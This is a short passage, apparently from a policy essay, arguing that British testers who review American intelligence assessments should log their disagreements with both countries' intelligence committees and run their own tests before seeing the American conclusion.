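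Allies that receive American secrets generally cannot share them without American permission, so a British tester who thought the NSA was wrong might be able to say so only to the NSA. An agreement could require testers to record any disagreement and send it to the intelligence committees in both countries. The testers would also need to run their own tests before seeing the American conclusion. British officials' conclusion that there was "no immediate threat" would be much more credible if they had reached it through such tests.
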